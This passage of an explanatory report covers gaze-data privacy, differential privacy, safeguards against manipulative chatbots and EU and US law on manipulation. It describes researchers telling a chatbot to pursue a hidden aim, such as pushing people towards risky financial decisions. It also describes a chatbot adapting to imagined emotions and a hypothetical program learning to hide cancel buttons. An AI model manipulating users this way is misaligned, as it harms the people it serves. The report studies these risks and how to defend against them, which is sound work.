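A stricter approach is to withhold gaze data from apps altogether, as Apple says it does on the Vision Pro. Apple's reason, quoted by AppleInsider, is that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process". According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), Apple does not receive this eye input either. Google's system for headsets and glasses lets wearers decide whether to give apps access to eye tracking. Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR* says apps must request one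 permission for low-precision eye tracking, for instance to animate an avatar, and another for precise gaze.

David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues (2021), in *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data*, propose a compromise in which a "gatekeeper" program gives apps summaries instead of the raw recording, which contains patterns that identify people. An advertiser could ask how many fixations fell on an ad and how long they lasted. This would protect a shopper's identity, but a store could still learn that she spent eight seconds looking at the price of a coat and infer that she was hesitating. Withholding gaze data altogether would prevent this, but it would also keep an app from noticing that someone is confused and offering help.

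Apps can sometimes work out where a wearer is looking even when the headset withholds its eye-tracking data. Many headsets save computing power by drawing in full detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) showed that an app could estimate gaze from the resulting changes in graphics performance, without permission to use the eye tracker. The average error was 1.1 to 4.4 degrees, depending on the equipment, while headset eye trackers are typically accurate to 2 or 3 degrees. At a distance of one metre, an error of 4.4 degrees is about 8 centimetres, small enough to tell which coat someone is looking at but perhaps not which label. The researchers also built software that reliably detected the attack, although an attacker might adapt to it.

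An avatar's eyes can also reveal the wearer's gaze. In *GAZEploit* (2024), researchers used them to infer what 30 headset wearers were typing, and the right key was among their top five guesses more than 80% of the time. A headset maker that promises to keep gaze data from apps therefore has to check everything on the device that depends on gaze.

### Adding noise

If an app does need gaze data, the headset can blur the data first to make predictions about the wearer less accurate. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, were the first to apply it to eye tracking. They give the example of a database of how often people fixate while reading. The average should come out almost the same whether or not a woman called Alice has contributed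 her data. To achieve this, software adds random noise to the answer. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible outputs *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one entry. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy and more noise.

Suppose a headset reports whether a shopper looked at an ad for debt relief, but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The chance of a "yes" is then 75% if she looked and 25% if she didn't, so exp(*ε*) is 3 and *ε* is about 1.1. A lender who sees a "yes", and had thought both equally likely, can be only 75% sure that she looked.

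The lender can still learn about shoppers in general. If 400 of 1,000 shoppers looked at the ad, the headsets will send about 450 "yes" reports, of which 300 are true and 150 false. The lender can use the known error rate to estimate that about 400 looked. Differential privacy is meant to preserve this kind of information about groups, so it does not stop a seller from building a population model and showing everyone the ad that works best on average. It mainly restricts individual models, which so far add little to a good population model's predictions of where someone will look next.

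Noise also protects less when a headset repeatedly reports similar information. If the headset answered the question about the debt ad five times with fresh noise, the majority answer would be right about 90% of the time. Consecutive gaze readings are very similar, and *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) warns that standard forms of differential privacy are vulnerable to such correlated data.

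The loss of usefulness from adding noise to eye-tracking data varies a lot between tasks. Steil and colleagues tested their method on 20 people reading in virtual reality. The noise prevented software from identifying the readers or inferring their gender, but software could still tell what type of document they were reading. A reading assistant could use that information, but so could an advertiser who wants to know what someone is reading about. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) describes a game in which strong protection (*ε* = 0.5) reduced scores only modestly and players still tended to enjoy themselves. It cautions that in other real-time uses, the noise needed for a guarantee can spoil the experience.

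Some methods give up the mathematical guarantee to disturb the data less. The ones David-John and colleagues tested reduced the rate at which software identified people from as much as 85% to as little as 30%, and added less than 1.5 degrees of error to gaze predictions. Another method, used in *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024), replaces each gaze reading with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds. This blends three to six typical fixations, but a shopper's eight-second stare at a price would still show up. Headsets also record head movements, and Maynard and colleagues note that protecting only some sensors may leave people identifiable through the others.

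### Fitting the noise to what people consider private

Adding strong noise to everyone's data removes information that many people would not mind sharing. In *Gaze3P*, Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from people's gaze how much protection they want. They showed 100 people photographs, half of which contained something private, such as a credit card or medical record. People looked at each photograph for five seconds, imagining that it was on their own phone, and rated it from 1 (very private) to 7 (very safe to share).

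Using gaze alone, the best model trained on everyone's data predicted with 64% accuracy (chance was 50%) whether a person considered a photograph private. The best model trained on one person's data reached 81%. Adding information about the photograph itself raised accuracy to as much as 97%, so gaze was far from the best clue.

The researchers then converted the seven ratings into values of *ε*, in one illustration from 0.1 for the most private photographs to 5 for the safest. If someone is trying to decide between two equally likely possibilities, differential privacy limits their chance of being right to

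exp(*ε*) / (1 + exp(*ε*)).

This is 52.5% when *ε* is 0.1 and 99.3% when *ε* is 5, so the "safest" photographs get almost no protection.

The table shows how different amounts of noise affected the tasks of counting the documents people had searched for and predicting what a person was searching for. The last row gives the range for four ways of converting ratings into *ε*.

| How the researchers set the noise | Count of documents | Correct predictions |
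|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100 | 68% |
| Strictest level for everyone | 76 | 38% |
| Random levels | 84 | 55% |
| Levels fitted to what people consider private | 86 to 90 | 58 to 63% |

Fitting the noise recovered much of the lost accuracy, but setting the noise levels at random achieved most of the same gain, so the main benefit seems to have come from relaxing the strictest setting. With another learning method, predictions were correct 43 to 46% of the time with fitted noise and 43% with random noise. In a follow-up, 20 participants looked at what an attacker could reconstruct from the protected data and gave it an average of 3.8 out of 5 for how well it matched their expectations of privacy.

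The larger difficulty is that information can be useful for manipulation without seeming private. Most people would probably rate a photograph of a coat as very safe to share, so this method would barely protect the gaze data of a shopper looking at one, even though a clothes shop would want that data. In a survey of 124 people, Steil and colleagues found that a clear majority were unwilling to share eye-tracking data with shopping assistants, while more than 80% would share it to help detect diseases early. People seem to care about who uses their gaze data and why, as well as what they were looking at.

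### Making adaptation visible

Even if an app has the data and can make predictions, a safeguard can expose or block the use of those predictions. Wei and colleagues, whose chatbot received pulse and pupil data, propose three safeguards but tested none of them.

They recommend a permanent indicator that shows when an agent has access to bodily signals and when it uses them to adapt a reply. The indicator should describe the data the agent receives, rather than display a guess such as "you seem anxious" that may be wrong. Announcing the sensing once may not be enough, as one participant's comment suggests: "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Abdrabou and colleagues add that people who have agreed to eye tracking may later forget that it is happening. People might also get used to a permanent indicator and stop noticing it.

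The second proposal is a mode that removes both the signals and the instructions to act on them but keeps the rest of the service. Removing the signals alone would not be enough, because in the pilot study the chatbot sometimes adapted to an imagined emotional state when it had only the instructions. Even with this mode on, a shopping app that had switched off the eye camera could still infer hesitation from how long someone stops scrolling, so a broader version would also have to turn off adaptation to recent behaviour.

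The researchers also want systems to log which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. An auditor could then rerun a conversation using another person's pulse data. However, the company would keep the log, and a complete record of someone's bodily signals would itself be sensitive. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) recommends similar indicators, private modes and independent audits for smart glasses, along with tools for deleting stored data.

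To test these proposals, researchers could randomly assign people to get an indicator, a mode without sensing, or neither, and measure how much a persuasive chatbot changed their opinions. They would also need to record whether people noticed the indicator and how many used the mode.

### Exposing a chatbot's tactics

The last chance to intervene is when the influence reaches the person. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The researchers asked 488 Americans to rate the truth of various statements from 0 to 100. Each person then chose a related topic and asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had told the chatbot to pursue a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

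About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a compulsory notice after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label marked each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. A summary that people could open at any time counted the tactics used so far.

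After seven to ten messages, people using the ordinary window had moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People using the interface had moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjustment for differences between topics, the interface reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

This is a large effect, but the interface relied on information that would not be available outside the laboratory. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it planned to use, and the labels came from these plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a language model's agreement with them was no higher than 0.11. A seller would have no reason to share its chatbot's plans, so at present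 the interface could not protect users from an uncooperative company.

The experiment also does not show which part of the interface worked. The comparison group received no warning at all, so the single notice may have had as much effect as all the labels and explanations. Some participants may have reported a smaller change because they did not want to admit that a chatbot they knew was manipulative had swayed them. Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the researchers could not check whether the interface would make people reject good advice from an honest one.

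### Whether awareness reduces influence

People sometimes think less of a source they have been warned about but are still influenced by it. This may have happened when Wei and colleagues disclosed the sensing, because ratings of the chatbot fell but opinion change did not. They cite Gamage and colleagues, who found that labels on AI-generated social media posts changed people's beliefs about whether AI was involved but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts. Warnings can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

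The interface that Smith and colleagues tested reduced trust more than it reduced influence. On a seven-point scale, people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions averaged 3.51 with the interface and 5.02 without it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The interface reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 0.50 standard deviations and their plans to act on the advice by 0.52. It had no significant effect on how confident people were in their beliefs afterwards.

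Perhaps this warning worked better than others because it told people what the chatbot was promoting and which words it used to do so. Someone who learns that a chatbot is promoting risky investments knows which advice to doubt, but she wouldn't if she learned only that it can read her pulse. To test this explanation, researchers could compare a notice about what the chatbot promotes with a notice about its sensors.

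Even with the labels, people went along with the chatbot in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along more often also moved further towards its position, but this may be because people who were easier to persuade argued less.

Labels seem less likely to help against steering by gaze. In the experiments that timed a question to people's eye movements, the software made no argument, so there would be no words to highlight. An interface could tell the diner that the menu had prompted her to order while she was looking at the veal, but by then she would already have ordered and would need a chance to change her mind.

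### Friction and training

Friction means adding a step or delay that gives people time to reconsider. Smith and colleagues had to decide how much friction users would tolerate, and they interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. Hardly anyone used a panel of detailed warnings that stayed open beside the chat, and most people did not want repeated interruptions, so the final version interrupts them only once. Repeated warnings can also lose their effect as people get used to them.

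In the experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues on selling personal data, removing time pressure on pages with dark patterns reduced inconsistent choices by less than 4 percentage points, a smaller effect than removing the dark patterns had. This is rough evidence that a compulsory pause might help a little but would be a poor substitute for removing the dark patterns.

Training people to recognise tactics before they encounter them seems to help moderately. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that covered advance warnings and "inoculation", in which people see a weakened form of an argument and learn how to resist it. On average, these increased resistance to persuasion by 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, about 65% of prepared people would resist more than the average unprepared person. It is less clear how long the protection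 from a single session lasts. Training also depends on people noticing the tactic, and a prompt timed to their own glances is hard to notice.

A warning can also encourage people to stay in a conversation they would be better off leaving. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could suggest it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Their study required every participant to send at least seven messages, so it could not measure whether the warnings made people leave.

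### Testing models before release

Developers can test a model for manipulation before anyone uses it. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track. In 2024, the company tested whether its o1 model could persuade another model to give it money. It also compared o1's arguments with replies that people had posted on a Reddit forum. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025, the same year Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework.

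The o1 tests used only text, so they did not measure whether a model becomes more persuasive when it can track someone's gaze or pulse. A developer could test this before release by comparing conversations in which the model receives the listener's own signals with conversations in which it receives someone else's.

Unlike users, developers can also instruct a model to write down its plans, as Smith and colleagues did. The researchers suggest using the written plans to stop a manipulative reply before it reaches the user. This would work only if the written plan matched what the model was doing.

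A test of the model alone would still miss manipulation that comes from the product around it. One company may add an eye-tracking camera and a sales target to a chatbot that another company trained, and a program that moves a cancel button to where a customer seldom looks may not use a language model. Testers would have to examine the finished product with its sensors on and its sales target in place.

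## What the law forbids

Companies can leave out most of these safeguards unless a law requires them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with manipulation by software more directly than most laws. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices, and the first two bans, points (a) and (b), concern manipulation. They have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

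Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, which explains how it interprets them. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

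### The two bans on manipulation

Point (a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have;
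- her decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define the three kinds of technique. In the guidelines, the Commission interprets "subliminal" broadly to include pictures that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, where drawing attention to one thing makes people miss another. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or situations that make people easier to influence. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

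Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives. The hypothetical program that learned to hide each customer's cancel button could therefore meet the second condition. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

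The Commission borrows from consumer law for the third condition. Regulators must prove that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour substantially, but not that it did. To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the draft law, had proposed a similar definition of an informed decision that included understanding the AI's influence.

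Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, its context, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed.

Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm, but regulators do not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

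### Glasses that wait until the wearer is tired

Suppose a pair of smart glasses runs the shopping app that offers a warranty when its user's eyes suggest she is tired. The warranty costs €60 and the offer is truthful, but nobody has told her how it was timed.

The first condition depends on how the software works. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, so a trained model that estimates fatigue should count. A fixed rule written entirely by a programmer might not, even if it worked just as well. Pärnamets and colleagues used such a rule to time people's moral decisions in their experiment.

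The glasses probably meet the second condition. The Commission's guidelines give a very similar example of manipulation, in which an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the company disclosed the timing and the wearer freely agreed to it, the company could argue that it was only persuading her, because the Commission treats transparency and consent as signs of lawful persuasion. However, Recital 29, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the bans, also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist.

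It is harder to show that the glasses impaired her decision. The company could argue that they did not, because she was already tired. A regulator could reply that she did not know the glasses had chosen the moment, so she lacked part of what the Commission says an informed decision requires.

The regulator would also need evidence that the timing changes what people buy. Suppose the company's records show that 50 of every 1,000 wearers buy the warranty when the offer comes at a random time, and 60 when it comes while they are tired. The timing accounts for about 10 of the 60 sales, but nobody can tell which ones. This difference would suggest that the glasses can change decisions, but the company could call the influence minor, and the ban does not cover minor influences. The Commission tells regulators to consider an average member of the targeted group, or a specific person if the manipulation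 is highly personalised, but does not say how large the effect must be.

The outcome of this case depends on whether the harm is significant. Losing €60 would not seriously harm most people, and EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. If a million wearers each lost €60, the total would be €60 million, but that would probably still not meet the requirement. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case".

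The answer might change if the glasses offered her an €8,000 loan at a very high interest rate, because it could leave her in serious debt. It might also change if they kept selling her things, because Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time. An unnecessary €60 purchase every week would cost her about €3,100 a year. So whether the ban applies depends more on what the glasses sell than on how they use her gaze.

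Point (b) would not help her, because fatigue is not an age, a disability or a social or economic situation. The Commission excludes even loneliness from point (b) because anyone may experience it, but says point (a) may cover systems that exploit it. Its list of beneficial uses includes systems that detect drowsiness in drivers and alert them to rest.

Another part of the Act requires companies that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. But the Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so this duty probably wouldn't apply to glasses that detected only tiredness. It might apply to glasses that inferred from a person's eyes that they intended to buy something, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions.

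No regulator appears to have announced a fine under either manipulation ban. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and the latest additions to Article 5 both concern other problems. The additions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

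### Weaknesses of groups and of individuals

The draft Act was narrower. It banned subliminal techniques and systems that exploited groups made vulnerable by age or disability. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that both bans missed the main danger, which is that software can find and exploit the weaknesses of particular people, including lapses in attention.

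Cohen adopts the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hiding a message and hiding the intention behind it. A picture of diseased lungs that flashes by in a film is a hidden message. If a tobacco company pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, teenagers can see the cigarettes but not the company's intention. The draft's ban on subliminal techniques covered only hidden messages, so it would not have covered the warranty offer, which the wearer can read.

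Cohen also pointed out a practical problem with banning subliminal messages. Regulators can learn of such a message only if the manipulator reveals it or somebody notices it, and if somebody notices it, the manipulator can argue that it was not subliminal.

The final version of point (a) addresses much of this criticism. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones. The ban now also applies to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to an individual's personal data. Point (b) now also covers people's social and economic situations, but it still protects them as members of groups. The Commission says that a "specific" situation does not mean a unique individual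 characteristic.

Cohen's objections to the harm requirement are still relevant, although the draft covered only physical and psychological harm and the final text adds financial harm. The final text also requires any harm to be significant. Cohen considers manipulation undesirable even when it benefits people, because it denies them the chance to reflect on the manipulator's aims. The Act does not prohibit manipulation on that ground. One of the Commission's examples of a permitted system is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking.

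### What other European rules add

Other EU laws apply to smaller harms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a gaze record as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. The company behind the glasses therefore needs a legal basis for using the record, such as consent, and must tell the wearer what it uses the record for. If it collected her gaze data to adjust the display, it could not simply reuse the data to time advertisements.

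The GDPR has stricter rules for health data and for biometric data used to identify someone. A company can time an offer without identifying the wearer by her eyes, so the biometric rules might not apply. But an estimate of her fatigue might count as health data, and a prediction that she is autistic almost certainly would, because the Court of Justice has interpreted the category to include data that reveal someone's health indirectly. If either counts as health data, the company would usually need her explicit consent.

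Data protection authorities also treat dark patterns as a breach of the GDPR's fairness requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a decision, which TikTok is challenging in court, that the company broke this requirement by nudging children towards public settings. But the GDPR places few limits on the use of a population model, because a company that chose an ad with TRIBE v2, for example, would not need any data about the people who saw it.

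The Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so the ban does not cover a shop that sells its own coats. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's main consumer law already covers. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

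The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law, seems to fit the €60 warranty best. It bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make an average consumer buy something she otherwise would not, and it does not require significant harm. The Commission notes in the guidelines that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. The directive also lets courts consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement, though they might not think ordinary evening tiredness is grave enough.

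On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing this directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on the proposal before it becomes law. Companies would then have 12 months before the rules applied.

Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An app on smart glasses would probably count as an online interface. The Commission could add to a list of designs that are always illegal, and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

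Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome several clarifications in the proposal. The proposal would recognise that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or disability, though the circumstances must be serious enough to impair their judgement. It would also count continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. Regulators could then examine a companion chatbot that keeps someone talking after she has said goodbye, even if she buys nothing.

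Some of the specific rules are narrower. Article 12 would ban ads that use profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health data. Article 13 would ban certain harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. That ban would have most closely matched the case of an offer timed to reach someone when they are tired.

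The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm each year, including the value of lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) credits the Commission with serious work but argues that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do themselves. This matters for gaze tracking because someone who doesn't know that her glasses time offers for when she is tired has no reason to look for a setting to turn this off.

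### American law on dark patterns

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's manipulation bans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

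In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. A million unwanted $60 warranties could therefore count as one in the United States, although they probably would not be enough under the AI Act. The FTC would still have to show that wearers could not reasonably have avoided buying the warranty. The company would point out that they could have read the offer and refused it.

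For subscriptions, the FTC can also use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The act requires sellers to disclose the main terms before they take a customer's billing information, obtain her informed consent and give her a simple way to stop recurring charges.

In 2023 the FTC used both laws to sue Amazon for signing people up to Prime without their consent and making the subscription hard to cancel. According to the FTC, customers had to go through four pages and click at least six times to cancel online, a process that Amazon's staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel, but did not admit wrongdoing.

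The case shows that regulators can act against a design that affects nearly everybody, without evidence that it exploited anyone's individual habits. It is less useful as a precedent for attention models because the parties settled before a court had ruled on all of the FTC's claims, and because the dispute was about consent and cancellation, not the use of gaze to influence customers. The FTC had also made a broader rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had not followed required procedure.

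### Whether gaze counts as neural data

Several American states have passed laws that protect neural data, meaning information from the nervous system. The states' definitions make it hard to include camera recordings of gaze, which show where the eyes point but don't measure the nerve activity that moves them.

| State | What the law protects | Camera recording of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, as a type of biological data used for identification | Possibly covered as other biological data, but only if used for identification |
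| California | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but not inferences from non-neural information | Probably not covered |
| Montana | Similar measurements, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation and movement | Not covered |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Probably not covered |

These definitions treat similar devices differently. Some smart glasses come with a wristband that detects electrical signals as the wearer moves her fingers. California's law could cover the wristband's data, since the signals come from nerves controlling her muscles. It probably doesn't cover data from a camera pointed at her eyes, even though the camera may reveal more about what she wants to buy.

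Predicted brain activity is even further from the definitions. When a brain-encoding model estimates how a typical viewer would respond to an ad, nobody has measured the nervous system of the person who later sees the ad. The scans used to train the model are neural data, but they come from volunteers. A model fitted to one customer's scans would be a harder case, because its predictions would partly depend on a measurement of her brain.

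Even when a neural data law applies, it mostly gives people control over their data. Colorado and Connecticut require consent before a company processes sensitive data, and California lets consumers limit some uses of such data. All three states do not recognise consent obtained through dark patterns. But if a customer had properly agreed to share her brain data, these laws would give her little protection against an advertiser who used the data to influence her.

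EU law has no separate category of this kind. Elizalde Carranza examines how the AI Act's bans might apply to neurotechnology, including those on manipulative techniques and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

The UN agency UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. The recommendation is broader than the American state laws because it also addresses data from outside the nervous system, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. It would therefore be relevant to glasses that estimate fatigue from gaze.

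The recommendation is not a treaty, and UNESCO cannot fine a company or government that ignores it. Under UNESCO's constitution, member states must submit recommendations to their own authorities within a year and report on what they have done. Governments may use the text as a model for binding laws, but the wearer of the glasses could not sue the company for violating the recommendation itself. It may have especially little influence in the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

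### The case against broader bans

Lawmakers could bring the €60 warranty under the AI Act's ban by removing the requirement of significant harm. The ban would then depend much more on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. The Future of Privacy Forum already considers parts of the test highly subjective, such as whether a technique influences how people form values and opinions. A ban on exploiting people's attention could also apply to a bright sale sign. Because fines can reach 7% of turnover, companies might drop harmless designs to be safe. The Commission says regulators should interpret the present bans narrowly because the penalties are so high.

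Proving causation would still be difficult. Cohen, who wants stronger rules, expects regulators to have trouble linking the workings of an opaque system to a particular harm. The experiments on timing and gaze changed only a few choices in every hundred, and a regulator examining one purchase cannot know whether it was one of the choices that changed.

Lawmakers can ban a technique without requiring proof that it worked. EU broadcasting law already does this for subliminal advertising, as Cohen notes. But regulators may then spend their time on techniques that have little effect, while companies move to more effective ones that the ban does not mention.

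A broad ban could also remove uses that people value. Some paralysed people type by looking at letters on a screen, which requires software to follow their gaze and work out which letter they mean. A car cannot warn a drowsy driver without monitoring her. The Commission allows a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and the learner freely agrees. Exceptions can protect such uses but can also become loopholes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* urges caution about the exemption for medical treatment because digital therapies are still poorly regulated.

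A narrower rule could ban companies from using gaze or other bodily signals to choose or time sales offers. It would still allow eye tracking that helps a paralysed person type or detects that a driver is drowsy. Regulators could check what data the software used without having to prove that it changed a particular purchase. But companies could get around the rule by inferring tiredness from slower scrolling, or by showing everyone a warranty offer at eleven at night, when many people are tired.
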